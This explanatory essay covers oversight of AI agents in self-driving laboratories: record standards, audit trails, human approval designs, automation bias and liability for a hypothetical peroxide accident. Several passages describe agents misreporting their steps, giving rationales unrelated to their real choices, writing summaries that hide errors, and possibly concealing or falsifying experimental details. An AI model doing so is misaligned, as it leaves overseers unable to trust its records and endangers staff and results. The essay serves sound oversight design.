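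The uncertainty in the record comes from this chain and from the measurement itself. Suppose the purity of the dye contributes 1%, the weighing 0.5%, the flask 0.5% and the fit of the calibration line 1.6%. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 2%. The dilution adds 3% and the peak area 1.5%:

√(2² + 3² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.9%

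Doubling this gives ±8%, a range with roughly 95% confidence. The calculation also shows where to improve the method. Halving the uncertainty of the dilution would reduce the total to about ±6%, while using a perfectly pure reference dye would hardly change it.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires both a chain of this kind and an evaluation of the uncertainty. Its 2017 edition also requires people to record original observations when they make them, with the date and the names of those responsible for the work and for checking it. If someone amends a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note what changed, when and by whom, as in the entry for the redrawn baseline. The laboratory must also validate the software that manages its data before using it, which is harder if the software includes a language model that can behave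 differently after an update.

Laboratories mostly follow the standard to gain accreditation, which many research laboratories don't have. US rules on electronic records are legally binding but have a narrower scope. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), which dates from 1997, applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires under its other rules. It would cover records from many of a drug manufacturer's quality tests but not from a university's search for a better dye recipe.

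Part 11 calls for validated systems, restricted access and a secure, computer-generated audit trail. The trail must show the date and time of any action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. Each electronic signature must belong to one person. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including those on audit trails, but a company may still have to meet similar requirements under other rules.

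Both texts can change, so a laboratory should check the current versions before designing its records around them. Both also predate laboratory agents. If an agent works through a chemist's account and the audit trail shows only the account, a baseline the agent redrew will look like the chemist's decision. The record therefore needs to identify both the agent and the account holder.

### An intact record can still be wrong

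A laboratory can make its log tamper-evident by including in each entry the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 50, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 51. A person with full control of the log could recalculate every later hash, so the laboratory would also need to deposit the latest hash with an outside organisation from time to time.

OpenSDL doesn't have this protection. Zhang and colleagues note that the program itself only adds entries to its log, but that a user with enough privileges could change them. In Toronto, too, direct access to the campaign record was enough to change the injection limit outside the approval workflow.

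Protecting the log wouldn't correct the error from the mislabelled reference solution. The unaltered log would show that the detector, calibration and calculation gave 1.50 mmol/L, but the true concentration would be 1.35 mmol/L, below the stated range of 1.38 to 1.62. To find the error, someone would have to measure a reference solution from a different source.

A record can also be incomplete from the start. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that many systems rely on the agent to produce the record and check it against what happened, which agents rarely do. The recorded steps may therefore differ from the ones that ran. For example, an agent might list version 2.4 of the peak-analysis software when it actually used a copy it had edited. It is safer for the laboratory's own software to compute the program's hash when the program runs.

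Even an accurate list of steps may not support the claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that records should connect each claim to its evidence and to the evaluation of that evidence, because a reviewer often needs more than a log of the run. The dye record, for example, shows how the software got from a peak to 1.50 mmol/L, but contains little evidence that the peak came only from the dye. The reference dye leaves the instrument at the same time, but another compound could too. The claim needs a link to a separate test of identity, such as a comparison of mass spectra.

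An agent's explanation needs similar caution. If the agent writes that it chose well C5 because high doses of oxidant had given good results, the saved text proves only that the model produced those words. The model might have picked C5 because it came first in the list.

If the laboratory has kept the prompt, the settings and the model version, it can test this by rerunning the decision with the wells in a different order. It should do so many times, since the model's answers may vary. If the agent keeps choosing whichever well comes first, its explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If it keeps choosing C5, the order of the list probably wasn't the reason, although the explanation could still be wrong for another reason. The test also requires access to the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

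### Failed and excluded runs

Walters and colleagues write that the published literature on making materials overwhelmingly reports successful routes and omits failed ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether a recipe works every time or worked only once in ten attempts.

Suppose a laboratory injects the same sample four times and gets 1.50, 1.47, 1.53 and 0.70 mmol/L. The average is 1.30, or 1.50 without the last reading. Leaving that reading out is reasonable if the instrument reported an air bubble, but not if the only reason is that it looks wrong. The record should therefore include the reading, the reason for excluding it, and whether the laboratory set the exclusion rule beforehand.

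The Toronto software creates an entry for each measurement before it queues the sample, so an injection that never produces a result can still leave a trace. Liu and colleagues also report that the agent flagged one well as a poor-quality injection. They excluded it from the absorption measurements but kept it among the 26 usable wells. A label of "valid" or "failed" would not be enough here, because whether the data were good enough depended on how they were used.

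Some results also need a qualifier recorded with the number. In the wells with the least dye, the agent found signs of an impurity whose signal overlapped with the dye's, so it reported the amounts of dye as upper limits. If a database stored only the numbers, another program would treat the upper limits as measurements.

The format in *The Precursor Genome* has five labels for an X-ray scan: valid, bad for a manual reason, bad because of the hardware, failed in automated analysis, and superseded by another scan. The published version uses only "valid". Labels also need consistent definitions. The paper uses "transformed" in one place for a sample in which an ingredient broke down or turned into a variant of itself, and in another for any sample in which the ingredients were partly used up without making the target. A sample in which two ingredients combined to form an unexpected compound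 would fit only the second definition.

Zhang and colleagues propose labels for the cause of a failure, including a wrong proposal by the model, a rejected request, an unavailable resource, a device fault and a safety stop. If several things go wrong, the main label describes the first event that prevented normal completion. For example, if a cooling unit fails and the execution gate then stops the run, the main label is a device fault and the safety stop is secondary. Without this rule, an engineer counting failures might blame the gate even though it worked correctly. A separate label marks a run that nobody can reconstruct from its records, even if the experiment succeeded.

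Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia want published studies to report this kind of information routinely. Their ADePT framework scores laboratory robots on adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity. A robot could score well on all four and still have poor records, so they propose that researchers also publish at least the error rate of each step, the variation within and between runs, how the system failed and whether it recovered, and the full history of the data and protocol.

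Variation between runs is easy to overlook. If repeated injections from one plate differ by 1% but freshly prepared plates differ by 10%, a paper that gives only the first figure will make the method look far more reproducible than it is. The error rates would help another laboratory decide which steps to check before repeating the experiment with an expensive sample. For laboratories where people and robots work together, Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia also recommend publishing logs of safety incidents, which would begin to provide the missing evidence on accidents.

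### The cost of keeping everything

Instrument files are often much cheaper to store than video. A laboratory that makes 100 injections a day, each producing a 10-megabyte file, would generate about 365 gigabytes a year. Four cameras recording continuously at 5 megabits per second would generate about 79 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year's instrument files would cost about $7 a month, and storing a year's video almost $1,600.

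It therefore makes sense to keep all the instrument files, calibrations and changes, but only some of the video. A good rule would be to keep video of failed runs and of the runs behind every result the laboratory publishes or uses to plan expensive experiments, and to delete other video after a fixed period. If the laboratory kept video only of failed runs, it would have no video evidence for a success that someone later disputed.

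Besides storing the records, somebody has to maintain their formats, because a file is of little use if no program can open it ten years later. Companies may also refuse to share proprietary methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies publish hashes or simulated substitutes instead. An outsider could use a hash to confirm that a company hadn't changed a file since publishing the hash, but not to check whether the experiment it records was sound.

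Some questions about a result can only be settled by measuring the sample again. After scanning a sample with X-rays, the A-Lab puts the rest of it in a labelled vial for further measurements. If someone later questions a powder's composition, a chemist can check it by measuring the stored powder with a different instrument, provided the powder hasn't changed in storage and the label is right.

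## What human approval can and cannot check

A laboratory's records can show who approved an experiment, but not whether that person had a realistic chance of noticing what was wrong with it. That chance depends largely on when the laboratory involves them. They can approve every action, approve a whole campaign in advance, or step in only when an alarm goes off.

### Three approval arrangements

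| | Every action | Whole campaign | Alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | One command, such as "add 5 mL of reagent B" | The objective, the methods and the limits | A reading out of range or a failed step |
| Time to decide | As long as the experiment can wait, often a minute or two | Hours or days, since nothing has started | However long the process takes to become dangerous |
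| Errors likely to get through | Missing steps, and errors that only show up across several commands | Bad choices within the limits, and later changes in the laboratory | Anything that sets off no alarm, such as a wrong concentration |

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that comes close to the first arrangement. The agent works inside EOS, a program that coordinates laboratory equipment. It can read data freely, but a user has to approve every operation that changes something. Submitting a protocol is one such operation, so a single approval can cover many physical actions.

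The researchers gave the agent the same request for a colour-mixing campaign 35 times in simulated laboratories, and it got 33 right. In one of the two failures, it mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. A reviewer who saw only the command to mix would have had no reason to object. EOS also draws the whole protocol as a diagram, which makes a missing step easier to notice. However, the success rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes a user would catch.

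Someone who approves a whole campaign has more time and can consider the full plan, but has to accept experiments that nobody has chosen yet. Liu and colleagues report that in Toronto, the agent drafts the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher reviews the draft. This saves work, but a researcher who starts from the agent's list may not think of a limit that the agent left out.

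A reviewer who is contacted only when an alarm goes off gets no routine requests but may have very little time to respond. In the earlier heating example, the mixture passed its limit within two and a half minutes of losing its cooling. A chemist who needs ten minutes to reach the laboratory can't prevent that, so the automatic fallback has to. A stock solution of the wrong strength may not set off an alarm.

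Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia describe a compromise in which the planning software requests approval at decision points that people chose beforehand. A good point would be just before an irreversible addition, when the chemist can see what the vessel contains, which nobody could have known when approving the campaign.

### Approving every plan and all the code

Tobias and Wahab want people who understand the experiment to review and approve all experimental plans and executable code. The review would cover the hazards of the materials, the identity of any biological sequences and strains, and how the laboratory handles, mixes and disposes of everything. It would also cover how the laboratory would detect and contain a spill and shut down safely. After approval, the system must prevent changes to the plans and code. A supervisor who can pause or end the experiment must also be available.

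Their main reason is that AI isn't yet trustworthy enough to be in charge of safety. They also worry that one well-publicised accident could set back the whole field. The case is particularly strong for cloud laboratories, where the people who planned an experiment are far from the equipment and less likely to notice mislabelled materials in time.

Banning changes after approval makes sense because otherwise the approved version may not be the one that runs. Software could enforce the ban by storing a hash of the plan and code at approval and refusing to run anything that doesn't match. But the hash covers only the files, so if a technician replaces a 1% stock solution with a 10% one, the files still match even though the approval is out of date.

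A bigger difficulty is that a self-driving laboratory is supposed to change its plan after each result. This is manageable with an optimiser, which picks recipes within approved ranges without changing its own code. But a language-model agent may write new code mid-campaign, and under this proposal each new script would have to wait for a person to approve it. Reviewers also can't tell what a language model will choose by reading its code, as they can with a script.

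A laboratory that took the proposal literally would therefore have to either stop for approval of each new script or restrict the agent to tools people had already approved. The second option seems more practical, and it is quite close to approving a campaign within limits.

### Delegating the routine work

Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of two AI ventures, LabOS and MedOS, argues in an interview with the trade publication GEN that scientists should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles routine execution. He recommends adding this sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

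Cong compares this to self-driving cars, which he credits with 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same environment. People choose the destination but don't always need to drive. The comparison works best for operations that a laboratory repeats often, such as filling plates. It is weaker for a new reaction, which has no safety record.

Cong's recommended sentence is also only an instruction to a model and, like the AutoLabs prompts, can't guarantee compliance. The default would be much safer if the laboratory's software refused any action that wasn't in the protocol. Cong himself worries that people may trust AI systems too much when they connect them to important decisions.

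Liu and colleagues, who design bounded agents, similarly want to shift people's attention from routine iterations to exceptional decisions that need expert judgment. But they delegate more than Cong would, because their Toronto agent also interprets the results.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory where AI models act as principal investigator, experimentalist and manager. People built the apparatus. During setup, they configured and checked a safety agent with preset limits, including a maximum voltage and power.

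People can easily approve voltage limits in advance, because too much voltage can destroy a device whatever the scientific reason for applying it. They can't set a similar numerical limit to prevent a wrong interpretation of the results. This is a good argument for Cong's division of labour, in which people keep interpreting the results even if they delegate the handling of the experiment.

### What materials researchers wanted in 2023

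Hung and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute or a consultancy, asked materials researchers how much they wanted to automate. The survey ran from 23 March to 2 April 2023 and received 102 responses, 65 from people who did at least some experimental work and 37 from people who mostly did computation or theory.

Only 26% of the experimentalists were comfortable with automating their full workflow, which seems to mean about 14 of the 54 who answered an open question about what they would not want to automate. The others wanted to keep doing some tasks themselves, such as generating ideas, designing experiments, interpreting data and adjusting complex experiments as they ran.

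Respondents who considered themselves experts in laboratory automation had no concerns about trusting it, but non-experts did and wanted a way to check automated workflows without automation. Experts may have good reasons for their trust, but people who trust machines may also be more likely to become experts in them. Only 13 experts answered the question about negative feelings, so even if none reported distrust, the true share of such experts who distrust automation could be as high as about 21%.

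Hung and colleagues were surprised that respondents preferred not to automate tasks they considered unsafe. One concern was that people usually share the room with the robot, which may not recognise a hazard. The researchers also note that students may find watching a robot at least as dull as doing the chemistry, which is a problem for any safety plan that depends on their attention.

The survey probably overstates enthusiasm for automation. Hung and colleagues recruited through social media, materials-related Slack channels and research groups that had worked with Toyota, and they warn that respondents were probably more familiar with automation and AI than the field as a whole. The survey is also dated. It took place in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and its questions were about robots and hardware, not agents that choose experiments.

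### How well people oversee automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two well-known examples. In a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, people followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, so expertise doesn't fully protect against the bias.

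*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers tried three other designs and then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with this interface and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

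This is discouraging for laboratories, where a small error such as a misread concentration can ruin an experiment. The extra confidence could also make a reviewer less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A chemist would make the same mistake by confirming that every volume is within the pump's range without calculating the final concentration in any vial.

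The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias had experts do tasks from their own field. Where experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. A laboratory can't use these counts of studies to estimate how many errors its reviewers will miss.

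A chemist who approves recipes for their own project has expertise and a stake in the result, so they should catch more errors than an online worker. But if the agent is good, the chemist may approve hundreds of correct recipes before seeing a wrong one. Experiments on oversight usually need more frequent errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, so they may overestimate how alert a reviewer would be after a month of routine approvals.

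In the AutoLabs tests, an engineer overlooked a missing stirring command in a laboratory protocol. This is direct evidence that a competent reviewer can miss such errors, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose a laboratory's agent proposes 500 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take about 16.7 hours a day, more than two people could finish in eight-hour shifts without a break.

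A reviewer who faces repeated approval requests would probably start to approve them faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, and that this can go unnoticed for a long time before an error gets through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer every decision can be less safe than sending only some, because the reviewer tires.

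One alternative is risk-based sampling, in which a person reviews every high-risk action and a random selection of the rest. Suppose 20 of the 500 actions are high-risk, because they are irreversible or use a scarce sample. The reviewer spends ten minutes on each of these and two minutes on each of 48 routine actions, a tenth of the other 480. Review then takes 296 minutes a day, or about 4.9 hours, a saving of nearly 12 hours.

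To compare the errors, suppose that 2% of all actions are wrong. A tired reviewer who looks at everything catches half of the errors. With sampling, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in high-risk actions and 80% of those in the sampled routine actions. Over 100 days, with these invented rates:

| | Review everything | Risk-based sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 16.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
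| Wrong high-risk actions that get through | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Wrong routine actions that get through | 480 of 960 | 883 of 960 |

Sampling lets through almost twice as many routine errors but stops most of the serious ones. This is worthwhile if a routine error wastes a well of p-toluidine and a high-risk error destroys a sample that took a month to make, but not if the routine errors put false measurements into the record and nobody finds them later.

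Sampling is better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. If a faulty template affects 30 routine actions, the reviewer has about a 92% chance of catching at least one of them, although others may already have run by then. If only one routine action is wrong, the reviewer has an 8% chance of catching it.

The biggest weakness is therefore a dangerous action that the system has labelled as routine. Adding 5 millilitres of a reagent may be harmless in most experiments but dangerous in a vessel that already contains an incompatible compound. The laboratory's software should assign the labels, using rules that account for what is already in the vessel. If the agent assigned them, the same misunderstanding that led it to choose a dangerous action could also lead it to label that action as routine.

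The amount of human review an agent needs is hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 500 actions a day, that would be 196 reviews instead of 148. A laboratory would also want reliability well above 76% for irreversible actions.

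Reviewing related actions together can also reduce the load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. A person looking at the whole unit could notice the missing beaker. In software, the reviewer can reject a finished unit and restore the old version, but a laboratory would have to show the reviewer the proposed actions before the pumps start.

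### What a reviewer needs

An approval is worth little unless the reviewer can judge the particular risk. A programmer may be able to check a script's logic but not whether a mixture will decompose at 80 °C, so some plans need two reviewers. Reviewers can also lose their competence over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight requires and leaves people least prepared for rare events, when their judgment matters most. Reviewers who still do some experiments by hand would probably keep more of those skills.

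The reviewer also needs enough time to consider the request and ask questions. If a sample could spoil before the reviewer answers, the reviewer is under pressure to approve. The laboratory can avoid this by requesting approval before it prepares the sample, or at a stage when the material is stable.

The evidence also has to be easy to understand. Tobias and Wahab suggest visual symbols and short summaries in plain language. But a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. When the AutoLabs software mistook a diluted solution for the pure compound, for example, its summary could still have given the intended concentration. It would be better for ordinary software to calculate the final contents of each vial from the actual commands and the labels on the bottles. The reviewer should also see which steps are irreversible, how much of the sample is left and what has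 changed since the last approval.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a plan and stop an experiment without permission from whoever wants the result. Tobias and Wahab propose that the supervisor stop an experiment on evidence of malicious behaviour, including attempts by the AI to conceal or falsify experimental details. To do this, the supervisor needs access to records that the agent doesn't control. The power to refuse is also of little use if someone can bypass it, as happened with the injection limit in Toronto.

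A laboratory can test whether these conditions are good enough. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. For example, the laboratory could occasionally add a plan with a deliberate error to the reviewer's queue and block the equipment from running it. If the reviewer caught all of 30 such errors, the true miss rate for errors of that kind could still be as high as 10%. If the reviewer caught only 15, the laboratory would know not to rely on that approval to protect an irreplaceable sample.

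## Who answers for harm, invalid results and inventions

Even a good reviewer will miss some errors. When one of those errors hurts somebody, people ask who caused it, who deserves blame, who broke a rule and who has to pay. The answers can be four different people or companies.

### An accident at a remote laboratory

Suppose a start-up has made 50 milligrams of a new catalyst, its only sample, and pays a university to measure how quickly the catalyst breaks down hydrogen peroxide. The investigator, a chemist at the university, has an AI agent run the test at a remote laboratory. Robots there seal the catalyst and peroxide in a vial and follow the reaction by the rise in pressure. One company, the integrator, connected the agent to the robots, and the agent runs on another company's language model.

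The protocol calls for 3% peroxide, but the agent orders 30%. The pressure climbs too fast and the vial jams in its holder. A technician from a staffing firm opens it, and hot peroxide burns her hands. The catalyst is ruined, but the instrument recorded the first few seconds, when the reaction ran about ten times as fast as it would have at 3%. The agent assumes 3% in its analysis, so the catalyst looks ten times as active as it is. The investigator, who has heard only that a vial failed late in the test, publishes the figure.

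The agent's order, the jammed vial and the technician's decision to open it all helped cause the burn. The vial can't be blamed, so helping to cause harm isn't enough for moral responsibility. People usually deserve blame only if they knew or should have known about the risk and could have done something about it.

A legal duty is something the law requires of a person or organisation, such as training the technician. An employer can breach that duty even if nobody gets hurt. Liability is an obligation to pay compensation, and a company can be liable without being at fault. The agent can't be liable because, as Tobias and Wahab point out, no legal system holds machines liable for damages.

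### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the burn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument for this view. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, which is fair as long as the manufacturer or operator can predict its behaviour. Nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so blaming them for it would be unfair. The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody is responsible for the harm. *The responsibility gap* dismisses giving up such machines as unrealistic and concludes that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close the gap.

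A laboratory can deserve blame for letting an agent order strong peroxide with no limit on the concentration, even though nobody could have known that the agent would order 30% peroxide on that particular day. Language models are known to confuse concentrations, as the AutoLabs tests showed, so the laboratory should know about the risk.

A gap could remain if nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, for example if two compounds reacted even though every reference work lists them as compatible. But the same thing can happen to a human chemist, and people would normally call it an accident.

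Matthias also applies the argument to legal liability, where it is less convincing. The law can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that the company could have predicted the failure.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people were involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this gets harder as a system of people and technology becomes more complex. In the peroxide case, five parties each controlled part of the process. Good records help here because the difficulty is mostly a lack of information, but they don't help much if nobody had control.

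### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite mistake is to blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although the control room had no direct reading of the water level and the instrument the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

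Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled. But the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so a person in a crumple zone can still be partly at fault.

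Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The public also heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault.

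In the peroxide case, early blame is most likely to fall on the technician who opened the vial and on the investigator, if he clicked "approve".

This complicates Tobias and Wahab's proposal that people who understand an autonomous experiment should always be accountable for it. They worry that a company could otherwise dismiss an injury as "AI or machine failure", making it harder for the victim to get compensation. That is a good reason to name someone. But if that person can't change the software, refuse an experiment or get more staff, naming them mostly decides in advance who will take the blame for failures they have little power to prevent.

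Philosophers who defend "meaningful human control" require more than a person pressing a button. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the danger of strong peroxide in a sealed vial. At least one person also has to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. The peroxide laboratory fails the first condition if its software would accept any concentration, and the second if the investigator understands only the chemistry and the integrator only the code. The second condition doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, so two people could apply it to the same laboratory and disagree.

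Another answer is to place the duty on organisations. An employer decides how many approvals one person handles, which safeguards to buy and whether to stop work after a near miss. It can therefore be responsible for a badly designed system even if each employee acted reasonably. The risk is that the organisation pays and nobody explains what happened. A laboratory could reduce that risk by naming a manager with the duty to investigate and the authority to make changes.

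### The investigator

The investigator's responsibility depends a lot on what he saw before the robots started. If the screen showed "30% hydrogen peroxide" beside a protocol that called for 3%, he was careless to approve it. If it showed only "reagent P-2, 5 mL", his approval means little, given the limits of human review. He would be more at fault if he had told the agent to use whatever concentration worked best, and less if the laboratory had promised to enforce the 3% limit.

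The start-up's contract would probably be with the university, so the university would owe any compensation for breaking it. It would also matter whether the investigator had told the laboratory that this was the only sample.

Some studies must have one named person in charge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (21 CFR 58.33), each study has a study director with overall responsibility for its technical conduct and for interpreting and reporting the results. The director must be "a scientist or other professional" with suitable training, so an agent can't do the job. In the peroxide case, a study director would have had to make sure someone recorded the jammed vial and took corrective action, which might have exposed the false result before publication.

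These rules also require managers to appoint the director before the study begins, provide the staff and equipment, and have a separate quality assurance unit inspect the work. These duties give the director some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

According to the FDA, the rules took effect in June 1979. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations applied them to laboratory studies that support applications to research or market products the FDA regulates. The Environmental Protection Agency has an almost identical study director rule for chemical testing.

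Neither would cover the peroxide test. The FDA's rules cover safety studies and exclude basic exploratory work on whether a substance is useful or what its chemical properties are. Most self-driving laboratories do that kind of work, so the law doesn't require them to have a study director.

### The employer and the laboratory operator

In the US, the staffing firm's duties to the technician come mainly from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450. EHSO's *The OSHA Lab Standard* gives the standard's effective date as 1 May 1990, and OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* lists no amendment after 2012.

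The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires employers to have a written Chemical Hygiene Plan, review it at least once a year and train employees before they face a new kind of exposure. After a spill or explosion that probably exposed someone to a hazardous chemical, the employer must offer a free medical consultation.

For an AI-run laboratory, the most useful requirement may be that the plan specify which operations need prior approval from the employer or its designee. A plan written for human chemists might not mention a tenfold change in concentration, because a chemist would be expected to ask a colleague first. A laboratory that adds an agent should rewrite this part of its plan.

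The standard doesn't cover production work, or laboratory uses with no potential for employee exposure. A sealed robotic cell doesn't qualify for the second exemption if technicians open it to clear jams. Federal OSHA also doesn't cover students who aren't employees, or employees of state universities, although some states have their own programmes.

Because the technician works at another company's site, OSHA would generally expect the staffing firm and the laboratory operator to share these duties. The staffing firm would bear more responsibility if it had sent her without checking her training, and the operator would if it had never told her that the vials could be under pressure.

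If OSHA fines either company, the government gets the money. The technician would normally claim workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault but usually prevents her from suing her employer. She could still sue other companies. Whether the operator counts as her employer for this purpose depends on the state.

The operator probably had the most control over the physical danger. It stocked the 30% peroxide, chose vials without a relief valve and decided which requests the robots would accept. Earlier jams it had recorded and ignored would count heavily against it. Its responsibility would be smaller if the integrator had assured it that the software rejected peroxide above 3%.

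Tobias and Wahab describe a similar accident, in which errors in AI-generated code lead a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload materials and produce something noxious. They treat this as a safety problem if the error was unintentional and a security problem if someone sabotaged the code. A saboteur would bear most of the blame unless the operator had left its system badly protected.

The operator was also looking after the start-up's property. In the US and other common-law countries, a business that holds someone else's property generally has to take reasonable care of it, but a contract can limit what the business pays if it doesn't. Suppose the catalyst cost $400,000 to develop and the contract caps compensation at the $5,000 testing fee. The start-up might recover only that fee, even if the operator was clearly careless. A client should therefore negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance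 before sending an irreplaceable sample.

### The integrator and the model developer

The integrator's responsibility depends largely on which command the agent sent. If the command specified 3% peroxide and the integrator's code picked the first bottle labelled "hydrogen peroxide", the error was the integrator's. If the command wrongly specified 30%, the integrator may still be at fault for leaving out a check that its contract required. But if the operator later switched off a working check to save time, much of the responsibility moves to the operator. Investigators could settle most of these questions with a record of both the proposed and the dispatched command.

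The model developer is the party least directly involved in the experiment and may not know that the laboratory exists. It would bear more responsibility if it had advertised the model as safe for unsupervised chemistry, hidden a known problem with concentrations or changed the model without telling customers. If the integrator had ignored the developer's clear warning against using the model without independent checks, the developer would bear less.

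How much the technician receives depends on the liability rule as well as on how the court divides responsibility. Suppose a court sets her compensation at $300,000 and finds the operator 50% responsible, the integrator 30% and the university 20%. If the integrator is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, she gets $210,000. Under joint liability, she can collect the full $300,000 from the operator or the university, which then bears the loss of the integrator's unpaid share. US states have different rules on this.

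### What would change in the European Union

Four EU texts could matter if the accident happened there:

| Text | What it covers | Start date | Main exclusions for laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (2024/1689) | AI systems and general-purpose models supplied or used in the EU | In stages from February 2025, with duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 | AI developed and used solely for scientific research; testing before release, except in real-world conditions |
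| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software | Products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | Losses suffered by companies; property used only for work; free open-source software supplied non-commercially |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | The safety of machines sold or put into service in the EU | 20 January 2027 | Machines specially designed for research and for temporary laboratory use |
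| Annex 22 (draft) | AI used in manufacturing medicines | None yet | Research laboratories |

The Product Liability Directive would help the technician most. She could claim from the manufacturer of the robot or the software without proving carelessness, but she would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to her by contract.

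What counts as a defect in a language model is less clear. A model that gets one concentration in a thousand wrong might still be more reliable than a person. A robot that accepts 30% peroxide for a sealed vial with no relief valve would be easier to argue is defective. Claims may therefore focus more on missing safeguards than on the model's reasoning.

The start-up couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. It would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive also provides no compensation merely for relying on a false scientific result. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products and doesn't explicitly mention software.

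The exclusion in the Machinery Regulation would cover a prototype robot that a university builds for a short research project, but probably not a standard robot arm that a commercial laboratory buys for permanent use. An integrator or other company that substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety can take on the manufacturer's duties under the regulation. The older Machinery Directive applies until January 2027.

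The AI Act's research exclusion could apply to an agent built only to run catalyst experiments, but it doesn't apply to a general-purpose model that the laboratory uses for research. An agent that the Act covers isn't necessarily high-risk, since choosing chemical concentrations is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Software that serves as a safety component of a machine might be high-risk. The Act doesn't give the technician a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI but withdrew them in 2025, so a claim based on carelessness would depend on national law.

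Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. Regulators published the draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out generative AI and language models for critical uses. After the consultation, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess this exclusion and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

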